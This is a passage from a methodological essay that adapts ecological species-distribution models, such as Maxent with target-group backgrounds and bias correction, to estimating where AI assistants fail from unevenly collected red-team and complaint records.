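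For each value of *b*, Phillips and colleagues fitted two models using boosted regression trees. One used the 200 presences and all the absences, and the other used the same presences with 10,000 background points drawn evenly from the whole province. The presence-absence model's predictions stayed highly correlated with the true probabilities even when *b* was 100. The presence-only model's correlation fell quickly as *b* rose, and when *b* was 50 its map looked little like the map of true probabilities.

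The absences accounted for the difference because they showed where the surveyors had been. Visiting an area 100 times as often produces about 100 times as many presences and 100 times as many absences, so the share of visits that find the species does not change. The presence-only model compared the crowded southern presences with an even background. Several environmental variables in Ontario change steadily from north to south, so the model treated the surveyors' preference for the south as the species' preference for southern conditions.

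The presence-absence model's resilience depends on two conditions. First, surveyors must have some chance of visiting every part of the region. For an AI model, even a complete log gives no direct evidence about a language that nobody tried. Second, among sites with the same measured conditions, surveyors must not be more likely to visit those where the species is present. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a plant that grows on disturbed ground. It is common beside roads, where people also search most, so the second condition fails unless the presence-absence model includes disturbance as a variable.

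Red teams often break this second condition because they choose prompts they expect to cause failures. If their choice depends on something the features leave out, such as a misleading phrase, the failure rate estimated from the log will be too high for ordinary prompts of the same length and language.

Real records can be far more uneven than the simulated ones. Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which sampling intensity varied by a factor of tens of thousands. They also estimated the bias in real collections by testing how well Maxent could tell the recorded sites of a whole group of species from random sites. Across ten groups, the AUC ranged from 0.71 for plants in New South Wales to 0.95 for birds in Ontario. A high score does not prove bias, since the birds may really avoid part of the province.

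### Fitting the biased records

In the original four-region example, the testers' 215 failures include 140 on long prompts and 35 on prompts in other languages, so the length feature averages 0.65 and the language feature 0.16. In an even background, both average 0.5.

Maxent matches the two recorded averages. Its multiplier for long prompts is the 140 failures on long prompts divided by the 75 on short ones, or 1.87 instead of 4. Its multiplier for other languages is the 35 failures in those languages divided by the 180 in English, or 0.19 instead of 2.

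| Region | True relative failure rate | Relative testing effort | Relative rate on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English, long | 4 | 0.5 | 1.87 |
| Other language, short | 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Other language, long | 8 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

On this map, both English regions look riskier than either of the others.

Each multiplier is the true one times a factor that reflects how often the testers tried each kind of prompt. They tried between a twelfth and an eighth as many prompts in other languages as in English, depending on length, so the true multiplier of 2 for language is scaled by about a tenth, to 0.19. They tried between a third and a half as many long prompts as short ones, so the true multiplier of 4 for length is scaled by 0.47, to 1.87. Long prompts still look riskier than short ones because the true effect of length is larger than the imbalance in testing.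 For language the imbalance is larger, so the map makes prompts in other languages look less risky than English ones when they are actually riskier. To avoid this, the testers would have had to try more than half as many prompts in other languages as in English.

Changing the model's settings does not solve the problem. With the usual penalty (*c* = 1 in the formula for Maxent's tolerance), the multipliers become 0.23 and 1.62, so the estimate for language improves slightly and the one for length gets worse. Adding the product of length and language as a feature makes the map match the records exactly, so it reproduces the testers' habits even more closely.

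The error doesn't show up in the statistics either. With 215 independent failures, the 95% interval for the language multiplier runs from 0.14 to 0.28, although the true value is 2. If the testers kept the same habits and collected a hundred times as many failures, the interval would narrow to between 0.19 and 0.20.

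## Correcting for uneven testing

Since more failures from the same testing do not help, a correction needs information that the failure records lack. Ecologists' methods differ mainly in where they get that information.

### Known testing effort

Suppose the testers in the four-region example kept no log but can say how they divided their prompts between the regions. An analyst can then draw the background points in those proportions, instead of taking a quarter from each region. The map then shows each region's share of the failures relative to its share of the testing.

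| Region | Share of failures | Share of testing | Failures ÷ testing | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 27.9% | 60% | 0.47 | 1 |
| English, long | 55.8% | 30% | 1.86 | 4 |
| Other language, short | 7.0% | 7.5% | 0.93 | 2 |
| Other language, long | 9.3% | 2.5% | 3.72 | 8 |

With this background, Maxent's multipliers are 4 for long prompts and 2 for other languages, the true values. With an even background, they were 1.87 and 0.19. If the testers also know that they tried 10,000 prompts in total, the analyst can divide failures by prompts to get absolute failure rates.

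Phillips and colleagues describe a version of Maxent, called FactorBiasOut, that works on this principle. Among the distributions that match the average features of the records, it chooses the distribution *p* that is closest to the distribution of testing, σ, instead of the most even one. It measures closeness by relative entropy:

Σ *p*(*x*) log [ *p*(*x*) / σ(*x*) ]

The method then divides *p* by σ to remove the effect of the testing. If the assistant failed equally often everywhere, the failures would be spread as the testing was, so the method departs from that pattern only as far as the records require. When testing is even, the method is the same as standard Maxent.

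The analyst can use a random sample of the prompts that the testers tried as the background, and then doesn't need a formula for σ. Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches*, prove that with enough data this background gives unbiased estimates. A region that nobody tested has neither failures nor background points, so the analyst should leave it blank on the map.

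The correction depends heavily on the effort figures. If the testers believed that 20% of their prompts were in other languages when the true share was 10%, the multiplier for other languages would be 0.89 instead of 2, and the map would again show those languages as safer than English.

Analysts who have no effort figures sometimes estimate them from the records they are trying to correct. Maxent accepts a "bias file", a grid of sampling effort that sets how many background points to take from each place. *Mapping Species Distributions with MAXENT Using a Geographically Biased Sample* explains that the grid should ideally show actual sampling intensity, but this is usually unknown, so the study built its grids from the density of the species' own records. In the four-region example, matching the background exactly to the failures would put 28% of it in short English prompts, 56% in long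 English prompts, and so on. Every region would then appear to have the same failure rate. A smoothed grid removes less of the real pattern, but it still removes some along with the bias.

### The testers' other findings

Testers who record one type of failure often record others too, and these other records show where they were looking. Ecologists use the same reasoning in the target-group background, where the group is all the species that the same people record by the same methods. If people along a road reported wallabies and possums but no koalas, the missing koala reports are stronger evidence that koalas are absent than they would be on a road nobody used.

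Phillips and colleagues tested this on the same 226 species as later comparisons, from Ontario, Switzerland, New Zealand, South America, New South Wales and the wet tropics of Australia. They fitted each model twice, once with 10,000 random background points and once with the sites of all records from the species' group, such as every site in Ontario with a bird record. They had to score the maps against the separate surveys, because testing Maxent against presence records alone would have reversed the result.

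The table shows the average AUC over all species. Generalized additive models fit a smooth curve to each environmental variable, and adaptive regression splines join straight-line pieces.

| Method | Random background | Target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Maxent | 0.7276 | 0.7569 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.7275 | 0.7544 |
| Generalized additive models | 0.6993 | 0.7368 |
| Adaptive regression splines | 0.6964 | 0.7260 |

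Changing the background raised the average score by about 0.03, as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four methods.

The largest gain was for the golden-crowned kinglet, a bird that lives across most of Ontario and prefers old conifers. With a random background, Maxent's map looked like a map of where birdwatchers go. Its AUC was 0.3379, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so it usually scored a site without kinglets above a site with them. With the target-group background, the AUC rose to 0.8412. The new map covered most of the province except the southern tip, where the forest is mainly deciduous. It still wrongly predicted many kinglets in the far northeast, where there is little evidence that they breed.

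The correction helped most where the records were most biased. Across the groups of species, the rank correlation between the estimated bias and Maxent's gain was 0.87. In South America, the average scores of Maxent and boosted regression trees fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. Scores for Switzerland improved even though its records were extensive and of high quality. Those records came only from forests, so a random background had included many open sites that nobody had searched for trees.

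Phillips and colleagues also considered whether a target-group background might have helped simply by concentrating the model on the places where it would be tested, since the survey sites were often in the same kinds of places as the records. For the three methods other than Maxent, the gains followed the location of the survey sites more closely than the bias in the records. For Maxent, they followed the bias more closely, and Phillips and colleagues concluded that correcting it was enough to explain Maxent's improvement.

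Newer models show the same geographical pattern. Ryckewaert and colleagues found that a target-group background raised DeepMaxent's AUC from 0.593 to 0.732 in Canada and from 0.654 to 0.714 in the Australian wet tropics, but left it at 0.803 in South America. Their comparison also shows a gain of 0.039 for ordinary Maxent, which is less reliable because the two scores come from different papers. Phillips and colleagues ran both versions of Maxent themselves and found a gain of 0.029, though they averaged over species rather than regions.

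### A target group of failure types

For an AI model, the target group could be all the failure types that the same testers recorded. Suppose the 215 failures in the four-region example are invented citations, and the testers also recorded wrong arithmetic, ignored instructions and every other fault they noticed. The table shows three possible pools of records, each including the invented citations. The percentages are the share of invented citations in each pool, and the map's relative failure rates are the ratios between them.

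| Region | Invented citations | Pool if 10% of prompts fail in every region | Pool if 20% fail in the last region | Pool if all failure types rise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 60 | 600 (10%) | 600 (10%) | 300 (20%) |
| English, long | 120 | 300 (40%) | 300 (40%) | 600 (20%) |
| Other language, short | 15 | 75 (20%) | 75 (20%) | 75 (20%) |
| Other language, long | 20 | 25 (80%) | 50 (40%) | 100 (20%) |

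If 10% of prompts in every region fail in some way, the pool has the same proportions as the testing, and the map shows the true ratio of 1 : 4 : 2 : 8. If the failure rate for long prompts in other languages is instead 20%, the pool there doubles to 50. Those prompts then look no riskier than long English ones, although they lead to invented citations twice as often.

In the last column, every region has five times as many failures of all types as invented citations. The assistant is worse at long prompts and at other languages, whatever the task. The map is flat because invented citations make up the same share of failures everywhere.

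Botella and colleagues explain that search effort scales the records of the mapped species and those of the group equally. Dividing one by the other therefore cancels out the effort and leaves the species' true density divided by the group's. So the map is correct only if the group as a whole is equally common everywhere.

They confirmed this with simulated species along a single environmental gradient, using five patterns of search effort and 20,000 points for each fit. When the target group was spread almost evenly, its map was nearly perfect, even where a random background gave a badly wrong one. When the group was concentrated in the middle of the gradient, the map shifted the species towards the edges under every search pattern. The map was least accurate for a species that preferred conditions where the rest of the group was scarce, because dividing by a very small number exaggerates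 the species' density. Similarly, if testers recorded three invented citations on a topic and no other failures, invented citations would make up 100% of the failures recorded there. The topic would then look like the riskiest on the map, even if the assistant rarely fails on it.

Other evidence is more favourable. Barber and co-authors reported in 2022 that target-group backgrounds effectively corrected sampling bias in Maxent models. *Optimising occurrence data in species distribution models* (Moudrý, Bazzichetto and colleagues, 2024) cites that study in recommending the method for large citizen-science projects. *The spatial distribution of a hummingbird‐pollinated plant* (2025) used the method to map a plant of the bellflower family, estimating search effort from 101,748 iNaturalist records of the whole family in the United States and Canada.

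These results are compatible with Botella and colleagues' warning. A large group of birds or plants contains species that prefer almost every kind of habitat, so their preferences partly cancel out. The patterns of different failure types are less likely to cancel out, because they all come from the same model. An assistant trained on little Swahili text will probably invent citations, misread instructions and make grammatical mistakes more often in Swahili. A target-group map would then hide the weakness that a developer most needs to see. It would still show which failure types are unusually common in Swahili relative to other types, which can help a developer who already knows that the assistant is weak in that language.

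Ryckewaert and colleagues also tested a network trained to predict which species a record at a given site belongs to. Search effort cancels out in this method too, because the network only compares species recorded at the same site. Without any other correction, it scored 0.731 and DeepMaxent scored 0.720. With a target-group background, it scored 0.745 and DeepMaxent scored 0.767. They suggest that the network loses information about how each species' density varies between sites. A classifier that sorts recorded AI failures into types would also cancel out uneven testing but, if they are right, would lose information about how the density of each type varies.

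Botella and colleagues recommend a group that includes species able to live almost anywhere and has records from as wide a range of conditions as possible. The AI equivalent would be faults that have little to do with the prompt, such as a dropped connection. Even these need checking, since prompts that lead to long answers give the connection more time to drop. Botella and colleagues also suggest including the mapped species itself, which limits the exaggeration where the rest of the group is scarce. Phillips and colleagues found that leaving out the mapped species made almost no difference to their scores.

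The analyst should count all of the group's records, not just mark where there is at least one. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014) point out in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* that a background drawn equally from every map cell with a record cannot correct for differences between those cells. In the four-region example, every region has at least one failure, so this background would be the same in all four regions and would not correct for uneven testing.

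Finally, people have to have searched for every type of failure in the same places. If security researchers test for data leaks in English while users complain about bad translations in other languages, their pooled records don't show where either group looked. Leaks would appear rare in the other languages because the translation complaints would be counted as testing there, even though those users never looked for leaks.

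### Features that affect only the testing

Adjusting koala sightings for distance from a road can reveal which elevations koalas prefer, if roads affect only the sightings. An analyst of AI failures can likewise include a feature that affects only the recording, then give it the same value for every prompt when drawing the map. Fithian and colleagues call this regression adjustment and credit several earlier papers with it, including one by Warton and co-authors in 2013. They write the logarithm of the density of records as

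α + β·*x* + γ + δ·*z*

where *x* holds the features that affect where the species lives and *z* holds those that affect where people look. The map uses only β·*x*.

Suppose people can use an assistant through an app, which has a button for reporting failures, or through a programming interface, which doesn't. App users report 50% of the failures they encounter, and programming interface users report 5%. The assistant is the same in both cases, and fails on 1% of short prompts and 4% of long ones.

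| Route and length | Prompts | Failures | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, short | 8,000 | 80 | 40 |
| App, long | 2,000 | 80 | 40 |
| Interface, short | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Interface, long | 8,000 | 320 | 16 |

There are 10,000 prompts of each length, with 56 reports on long prompts and 41 on short ones. With all 20,000 prompts as the background, a model that ignores the route gives a multiplier of 1.37 for length. Including the route as a feature gives the correct multiplier for length, 4, and a multiplier of 0.1 for the interface. The analyst then draws the map as if every prompt had come through the app. A map for the interface would have the same ratios between short and long prompts.

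This works only if the route has no effect on failures. If the company gave the app different hidden instructions, part of the 0.1 could be a real difference in failure rate, and nobody could tell from the reports how much.

Adjustment also becomes imprecise when the features that affect failures are closely correlated with the features that affect testing. In their simulation, Fithian and colleagues gave one environmental variable a correlation of 0.95 with a variable that affected only the search. Adjustment removed the bias, but the estimate for the environmental variable became very uncertain. By the usual rule for regression, a correlation that high means an analyst needs about ten times as many records for the same precision. Fithian and colleagues also found that search effort in southeastern Australia followed the daily temperature range almost exactly, because most people live near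 the coast and the climate changes with distance from it.

Regression adjustment cannot fix the original four-region records. The testers chose prompts by language and length, the same two features that affect the failure rate, so there is no separate feature to hold constant. But uneven testing doesn't always need correcting. Moudrý and colleagues cite studies in which records made near roads still gave a fair picture of a species, because the roads passed through the full range of environments. Likewise, testing only on weekdays does no harm as long as weekday prompts have the same mix of features and fail as often as weekend ones.

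### Thinning clustered records

Thinning needs no information about testing effort, which makes it attractive but limits what it can do. An ecologist sets a minimum distance and deletes records until no two are closer than that. The distance can be measured on the map or as a difference in environmental conditions, such as temperature and rainfall. This assumes that a dense cluster of records reflects heavier searching rather than a more common species.

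If an analyst thinned the 215 failures to at most 15 in each region, 60 would remain and the map would be flat. The multiplier for other languages would rise from 0.19 to 1, closer to the true value of 2, but the multiplier for long prompts would fall from 1.87 to 1, further from the true value of 4. Thinning removes the effect of the failure rate along with the effect of uneven testing. Moudrý and colleagues give a similar example from ecology, where a species occupies one in ten sites of one kind and seven in ten of another. An ecologist who discards the repeated presences can no longer tell which kind the species prefers.

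Their review lists twelve studies of bias correction, and the evidence on thinning is mixed. Two recommend thinning by environmental conditions, another prefers thinning on the map over using a target-group background, and another finds that thinning does not necessarily help. Reviewers also disagree about what individual studies found. The review describes the results of the 2014 Maxent comparison that used bias grids as variable, but Çadırcı and Shahtahmassebi (2025), in *Entropy-Based Methods to Address Sampling Bias in Archaeological Predictive Modeling*, cite it as evidence that thinning is among the best methods. Moudrý and colleagues report that more recent studies have strongly criticised thinning by distance on the map.

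Target-group backgrounds also do less well in some of the twelve studies than in the work of Phillips and colleagues. Three studies of real biased records found that the method improved the models. Two studies of simulated species, one of which also tested thinning, found that correction made the maps worse for some species, particularly those with narrow ranges or narrow requirements, which need correction less. Similarly, a failure that occurs only when a prompt contains a table may already be mapped well enough, and a correction could add more error than it removes.

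For AI records, thinning is useful mainly for merging copies, because a minimum distance between prompts also merges copies with a few words changed. The analyst should thin the background in the same way and choose a distance small enough to keep distinct failures on similar prompts.

### Weighting records by their chance of being reported

An analyst can also leave the background unchanged and give more weight to records from places where a failure was unlikely to be recorded. If one failure in four is recorded, each recorded failure counts as four. The testers tried short English prompts 24 times as often as long prompts in other languages, so a failure on a long prompt in another language gets 24 times the weight of a failure on a short English prompt.

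| Region | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| English, long | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| Other language, short | 15 | 8 | 120 |
| Other language, long | 20 | 24 | 480 |

The weighted failures are in the true ratio of 1:4:2:8, and an analyst can compare them with an even background. But 20 records supply more than half of the total weight, and by a standard formula the 215 weighted records give about as much precision as 62 equally weighted ones. Matching the background to the testing gives the same multipliers and counts every record once, so it is usually the better choice when the analyst knows the testing effort.

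An analysis should use only one of the two corrections, because using both would correct for uneven testing twice. In the four-region example, using both would give relative failure rates of 1 : 8 : 16 : 192. Çadırcı and Shahtahmassebi use both in their study of archaeological sites in Utah, where surveyors had searched some areas much more than others. They weight known sites by the inverse of survey effort and also draw comparison points in proportion to that effort.

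Machine-learning researchers use weighting for positive-unlabeled data when some positive cases are more likely to be labelled than others. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate each labelled case's chance of being labelled, then weights the case by the inverse of that chance. The main danger is underestimating this chance. If the analyst put the chance for long prompts in other languages at half its true value, their weight would double to 48, and they would seem to fail 16 times as often as short English prompts instead of 8 times. *PUe* divides all the weights by their total, so an error that changes every weight by the same factor cancels out. It also penalises the network for giving labelled cases a chance near 1 and all the others a chance near 0.

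In one experiment on a standard set of small photographs, the positive cases were four kinds of vehicle, and one kind received 72% of the labels while another received 3%. PUe raised the accuracy of an existing method from 84.5% to 87.0%, but it made almost no difference when all four kinds were equally likely to be labelled. Across the experiments, the gains were mostly between 1% and 5%, and they shrank when some kinds had hardly any labels.

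PUe would probably not work on AI failures without outside information. A photograph of a truck always shows a truck, so if few trucks are labelled, the labelling must be the cause. A network trained on failure reports would learn the chance that a prompt both fails and gets reported. In the four-region example, weighting by the inverse of that chance would give every region the same total, so the map would again be flat.

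An analyst can measure the chance of reporting separately by planting known failures among the answers that reviewers read. In the earlier case, testing was even but reviewers caught 90% of failures in English and 30% in other languages, so the uncorrected map gave a multiplier of 0.67 for other languages. If planted failures revealed the two catch rates, the analyst could weight English records by 1/0.9 and the others by 1/0.3, which would bring the multiplier back to 2. The planted failures have to be as hard to notice as real ones, or the measured catch rates will be too high.

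### Adding a small random test

Random testing avoids the bias but finds few examples of a rare failure, while the existing records may contain many failures but are biased. Fithian and colleagues fit both kinds of data in one model. For species *k*, the logarithm of its density is α*ₖ* + β*ₖ*·*x*, and the surveys measure this directly. The logarithm of the density of its presence-only records is

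α*ₖ* + β*ₖ*·*x* + γ*ₖ* + δ·*z*

The term γ*ₖ* accounts for people recording some species more readily than others. The slopes in δ describe how search effort varies from place to place, and they are the same for every species. Each species with both surveys and records therefore helps to estimate δ, and that estimate can correct the records of the other species. Unlike regression adjustment, this works even when the same feature affects both the species and the search effort.

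Suppose testers also test 200 random prompts in each of the four regions. They should find two invented citations on short English prompts and 16 on long prompts in other languages. The second count is eight times the first, which matches the true ratio, but with so few failures the 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 1.9 to 34.

Suppose the assistant also makes formatting errors on 10% of prompts in both regions. The random test should find 20 in each, so these errors appear to be equally common. The original testers recorded 600 on short English prompts and 25 on long prompts in other languages, which suggests that they tested short English prompts 24 times as much. Dividing their 60 invented citations on short English prompts by 24 gives 2.5, compared with 20 on long prompts in other languages. The ratio is again 1 : 8, with an interval from about 1 : 3.3 to 1 : 19. The formatting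 errors alone give a more precise estimate than a direct count of invented citations. The joint model would use both sources, along with any other failure types the random test had measured.

The random test can help map invented citations even if it checked only for other failures. Fithian and colleagues note that a species with no survey data can still get an unbiased map of its range if other species have both survey data and presence-only records, and the same search bias. This could help when checking for one failure requires a specialist but a program can check for others. The map would show only relative failure rates, because estimating absolute rates still requires a random test for that particular failure.

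They tested the method on 36 species of eucalypts and their relatives in southeastern Australia, using surveys of 32,612 sites and an average of 764 presence-only records per species. Four of the species appeared at fewer than 20 survey sites. They estimated that people were about 10,000 times as likely to record a tree near Sydney as in the most rugged inland areas. For one species, *Eucalyptus punctata*, the presence-only model predicted most of the trees near Sydney and the coast, while the joint model predicted many of them in the western hinterland instead. Pooling the survey and presence-only data substantially improved predictions for species with little survey data.

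The assumption of a shared search bias was only roughly true. After the shared correction, *E. punctata* still had too many records near the coast, perhaps because its records are concentrated around Sydney. People also seemed to put more effort into recording rare species, so γ*ₖ* has to differ between species, and a survey of one species cannot supply the overall level for another.

AI failures could break the assumption in a similar way. If reviewers notice formatting errors equally well in every language but catch invented citations only a third as often outside English, a correction based on formatting errors would leave the estimated rate of invented citations in other languages too low by a factor of three. It is best to pool failure types that reviewers notice in the same way. An analyst can check whether one failure type shares the search bias of the others by letting its bias differ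 and seeing whether the fit changes by more than chance would explain.

To estimate how much their results could vary by chance, Fithian and colleagues resampled whole rectangles of land, each about 31 by 37 kilometres, because neighbouring records are not independent. An analyst of AI failures could similarly resample by tester, keeping each person's records together, because one person's prompts tend to be alike.

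### Matching the remedy to the record

A red team that saved its prompts but lost the results should use those prompts as the background. A team that published only its findings could use its other findings as a target group. The map would then show which failures are unusually common in a region compared with the rest, not how often the assistant fails there. In both cases, the testers may have chosen prompts harder than ordinary ones in ways the features do not describe.

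For user complaints, a company can sample its conversation logs for the background, because the logs record what people asked. But some users complain more readily than others. If only some users have a reporting button, the company can include access to it as a feature in the model. For other differences, such as those between languages, reviewers could read a random sample of conversations and see what share of the failures in each language had led to complaints. That sample would also serve as a small random test, so the company could combine it with the complaints in a joint model.

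If the model is still available, an outsider with a list of its failures can run a random test too. This is the strongest option for most failure lists and far cheaper than sending botanists to thousands of sites. The test has to use the same version of the model, and it works best if the testers also look for some common failures from the original records.

Public incident databases are the hardest to correct. Most entries don't include the input, so an analyst can map only broad features such as the sector or the kind of system. A target group made from the whole database would mix sources that collect different kinds of failure. Comparing each failure with others from the same source would be safer, but many sources would then have too few records to map.

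## Whether failures follow measurable features, and how far the pattern carries

Every failure map depends on the assumption that prompts with similar features fail at similar rates. If they didn't, a failure on one long French prompt would not help predict whether the next one fails, and the map would only list past failures. Knowing the testing effort doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because even a complete log covers only the prompts that somebody ran.

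A failure rate of 4% for long English prompts could arise in two ways. The assistant might have a 1 in 25 chance of failing on any such prompt, or it might always fail on one prompt in 25 and never on the others. The map looks the same in both cases. But in the second case, whether the assistant fails depends on something the features leave out, such as whether the prompt contains a table. If the share of long English prompts with tables rose from 4% to 12%, the failure rate would triple without any change in length or language.

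### Failing cells on a 25 by 25 grid

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to a map of AI failures. It describes each prompt by two features, how indirectly it makes a request and how much authority it claims. A language model scored both from 0 to 1, and the scores placed the prompt in a cell on a 25 by 25 grid. A search program then varied the prompts and sent 15,000 to each target model. Two other language models rated how harmful the answers were, and a cell counted as failing if its harm score was above 0.5.

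| Model | Cells filled | Cells failing | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are not failure rates, because the program kept only the worst prompt it found in each cell. On Llama-3-8B, it tried an average of 38 prompts per filled cell. If it had drawn them at random, a cell where 8% of prompts fail would have had a 96% chance of counting as failing, and a cell where 1% fail a 32% chance. As with batches of prompts, the share of failing cells depends on how many prompts the program tried. The program also built new prompts from the worst ones it had already found, which made failing cells even more likely.

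The shares also depend on the search method. Munshi and colleagues ran three other search programs on GPT-OSS-20B, with the same grid and the same number of queries. One found 73 failing cells out of the 395 it filled, or 18%. Another found 68 out of 160, and the third found none out of 217. Together with the 64% from Munshi and colleagues' own program, these shares differ too much to all describe the same model, though Munshi and colleagues take their higher share as a sign that their program finds the most informative regions. Repeated searches can also differ. Three shorter runs on Mistral Large 3 found an average of 146 failing cells, with a standard deviation of 77.

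If similar prompts fail alike, neighbouring cells should have the same outcome more often than chance would explain. This is hard to show on Llama-3-8B because so many cells fail that two neighbours would match 89% of the time even if the failures were scattered at random. On GPT-OSS-20B, the chance rate is 54%. Failing cells there are mixed with safe ones, and Munshi and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt can switch the model between failing and safe responses. The two features are therefore a weak basis for predicting how GPT-OSS-20B responds to a new prompt. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that using only two features loses information and that the true pattern probably has more dimensions.

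Claimed authority does seem to matter in all three models. The maps have horizontal bands where the harm score changes abruptly at certain levels of it. A Maxent model with only linear and squared terms could not reproduce several narrow bands, but one with threshold features could if it had enough records. Some of the bands may come from the measurement. If the language model that scored the prompts gave round numbers more often, some rows of the grid will contain fewer prompts, and so fewer chances to observe a failure.

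### Small rewordings

A rewording keeps a question's topic and language and usually changes its length only slightly, so it stays in the same region of almost any map. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rewording matters for 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. A language model wrote the new versions, and two automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The models answered without random variation, so only the wording could change the result.

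Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings, and up to 47% had conflicting results across wordings. Larger models were more stable. For GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, these figures were 3% and 15%. On factual questions, some of the conflicts were between answering wrongly and declining to answer. Those conflicts matter only if the map treats the two as different outcomes.

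An analyst can therefore trust the average for a region more than a prediction for a single prompt. But a small drop in accuracy can be a large proportional rise in the failure rate. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the school problems fell from 94.0% on the original wordings to 89.7% across all wordings, so its failure rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found, across six benchmarks, that most models did worse on reworded questions. The models may have seen the original questions in training, in which case the reworded ones are a better guide to ordinary use.

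Scoring methods can exaggerate how sensitive models are to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it uses an unexpected phrase. Scores varied less when a language model judged the answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined whether models put a living thing or an object first, and found no reliable change in the average behaviour of four models across 262 reworded prompts. Faghih and colleagues also found stable averages, but a stable average does not rule out changes on individual prompts.

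### Which features failures follow

Topic can be a poor feature for mapping failures. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' success varied widely between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, and that expertise in the subject did not explain the differences. A model may predict one fact about a group of people well and another badly, so a map with one region per subject would average the two.

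*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) took 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed and compared grouping them by meaning with grouping them by which models failed. Grouping by meaning alone left 45% of the tasks outside any group. Grouping mainly by which models failed left out only 3%, and 87% of the resulting groups mixed tasks from different benchmarks, such as general-knowledge questions and programming exercises. These groups were loose but reflected a real pattern, because when Saban shuffled each model's results 1,000 times, the shuffled results never fitted the groups as well as the real ones.

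These groups also helped predict the failures of a model left out of the analysis. Saban used the most similar of the other models to predict which groups the left-out model would mostly fail on, with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the others. An analyst could apply this to a failure map by running every recorded failure and background prompt through a few other models and using their results as features.

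Other useful features describe what a prompt demands of a model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science a question requires. A random forest was trained on these ratings, and on how easy each question is to guess, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. The table compares this predictor with two that used the text of the question, giving average AUCs over 15 models, the most accurate of which was OpenAI's o1.

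| Features | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three predictors did well on familiar tasks, so failures do follow measurable features, but not all of those features worked on new benchmarks. Word embeddings were nearly as good as the ratings on familiar tasks but slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because they captured how each benchmark is phrased. For GPT-4o, the embeddings scored 0.40, so the questions predicted to be easier tended to be the ones it got wrong.

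Features can also come from the tested model itself. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, measured the probability a model assigned to each part of its input, before it produced any answer. On five datasets of difficult language, such as idioms, these measurements predicted errors better than standard methods did. An outsider can use such features only if the developer reveals the model's probabilities.

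All these studies had records of successes as well as failures. They support the assumption behind a failure map, at least with well-chosen features, but they do not show that anyone could have found the same patterns from the failures alone.

### Where nobody tested

Where nobody tested, there are no failure records, whatever the failure rate. Corrections for uneven testing divide the number of recorded failures by the testing effort, so they can't estimate a failure rate where both are zero.

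A fitted model still predicts a relative failure rate for a region nobody tested. Suppose the testers in the four-region example never tried long prompts in other languages, and the analyst corrects perfectly for testing in the other three regions. The relative failure rates there are 1 for short English prompts, 4 for long English prompts and 2 for short prompts in other languages. Maxent multiplies the two effects and predicts 8 for the missing region. That happens to be right, because the example assumes that length has the same effect in every language. The records and the prediction would be the same if the true value were 1 or 16.

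Ecologists call this extrapolation, and it also happens when a numeric feature falls outside its range in the data. *Top ten hazards to avoid* (Soley-Guardia, Alvarado-Serrano and Anderson, 2024) describes two basic ways to extrapolate. A model can continue the fitted trend, or it can hold the prediction constant from the edge of the data, which Maxent users call clamping. Methods built on decision trees always hold the prediction constant.

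Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of prompts of 1,000 words, and the rate doubles with each extra 1,000 words up to 4,000, the longest that anyone tested. Continuing the trend to 10,000 words gives an impossible failure rate of 512%. Clamping instead assumes that the rate stays at its 4,000-word value of 8%, which is a guess. If the map showed only relative failure rates, nobody would notice that 512% was impossible. Soley-Guardia and colleagues recommend checking whether the curve for each variable is plausible beyond the data, and comparing the two methods to see how much the prediction depends on the choice. They also recommend marking the areas where extrapolation makes the map too uncertain to use.

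### Measuring novelty

To find those areas, ecologists measure how far new conditions are from the data. Maxent software can map this as a multivariate environmental similarity surface, or MESS, which compares a new site's value on each variable with the values in the reference data. A value outside the reference range gets a negative score, equal to its distance outside the range as a percentage of the range's width. If the tested prompts ran from almost nothing to 4,000 words, a prompt of 10,000 words would score about −150. A value inside the range scores between 0 and 100, with the highest score at the median. The site's overall score is its lowest score on any variable.

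MESS would miss the untested region in the four-region example. The testers tried long prompts and prompts in other languages, although never together, so both values are within the range of the data and the region scores about 15.

Meyer and Pebesma proposed a measure that can detect new combinations in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020). It defines an area of applicability, which *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes as the area where the model had data to learn from and where its measured accuracy should hold. For each new point *a*, the method finds the nearest training point *b*, using the distance

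√ Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²

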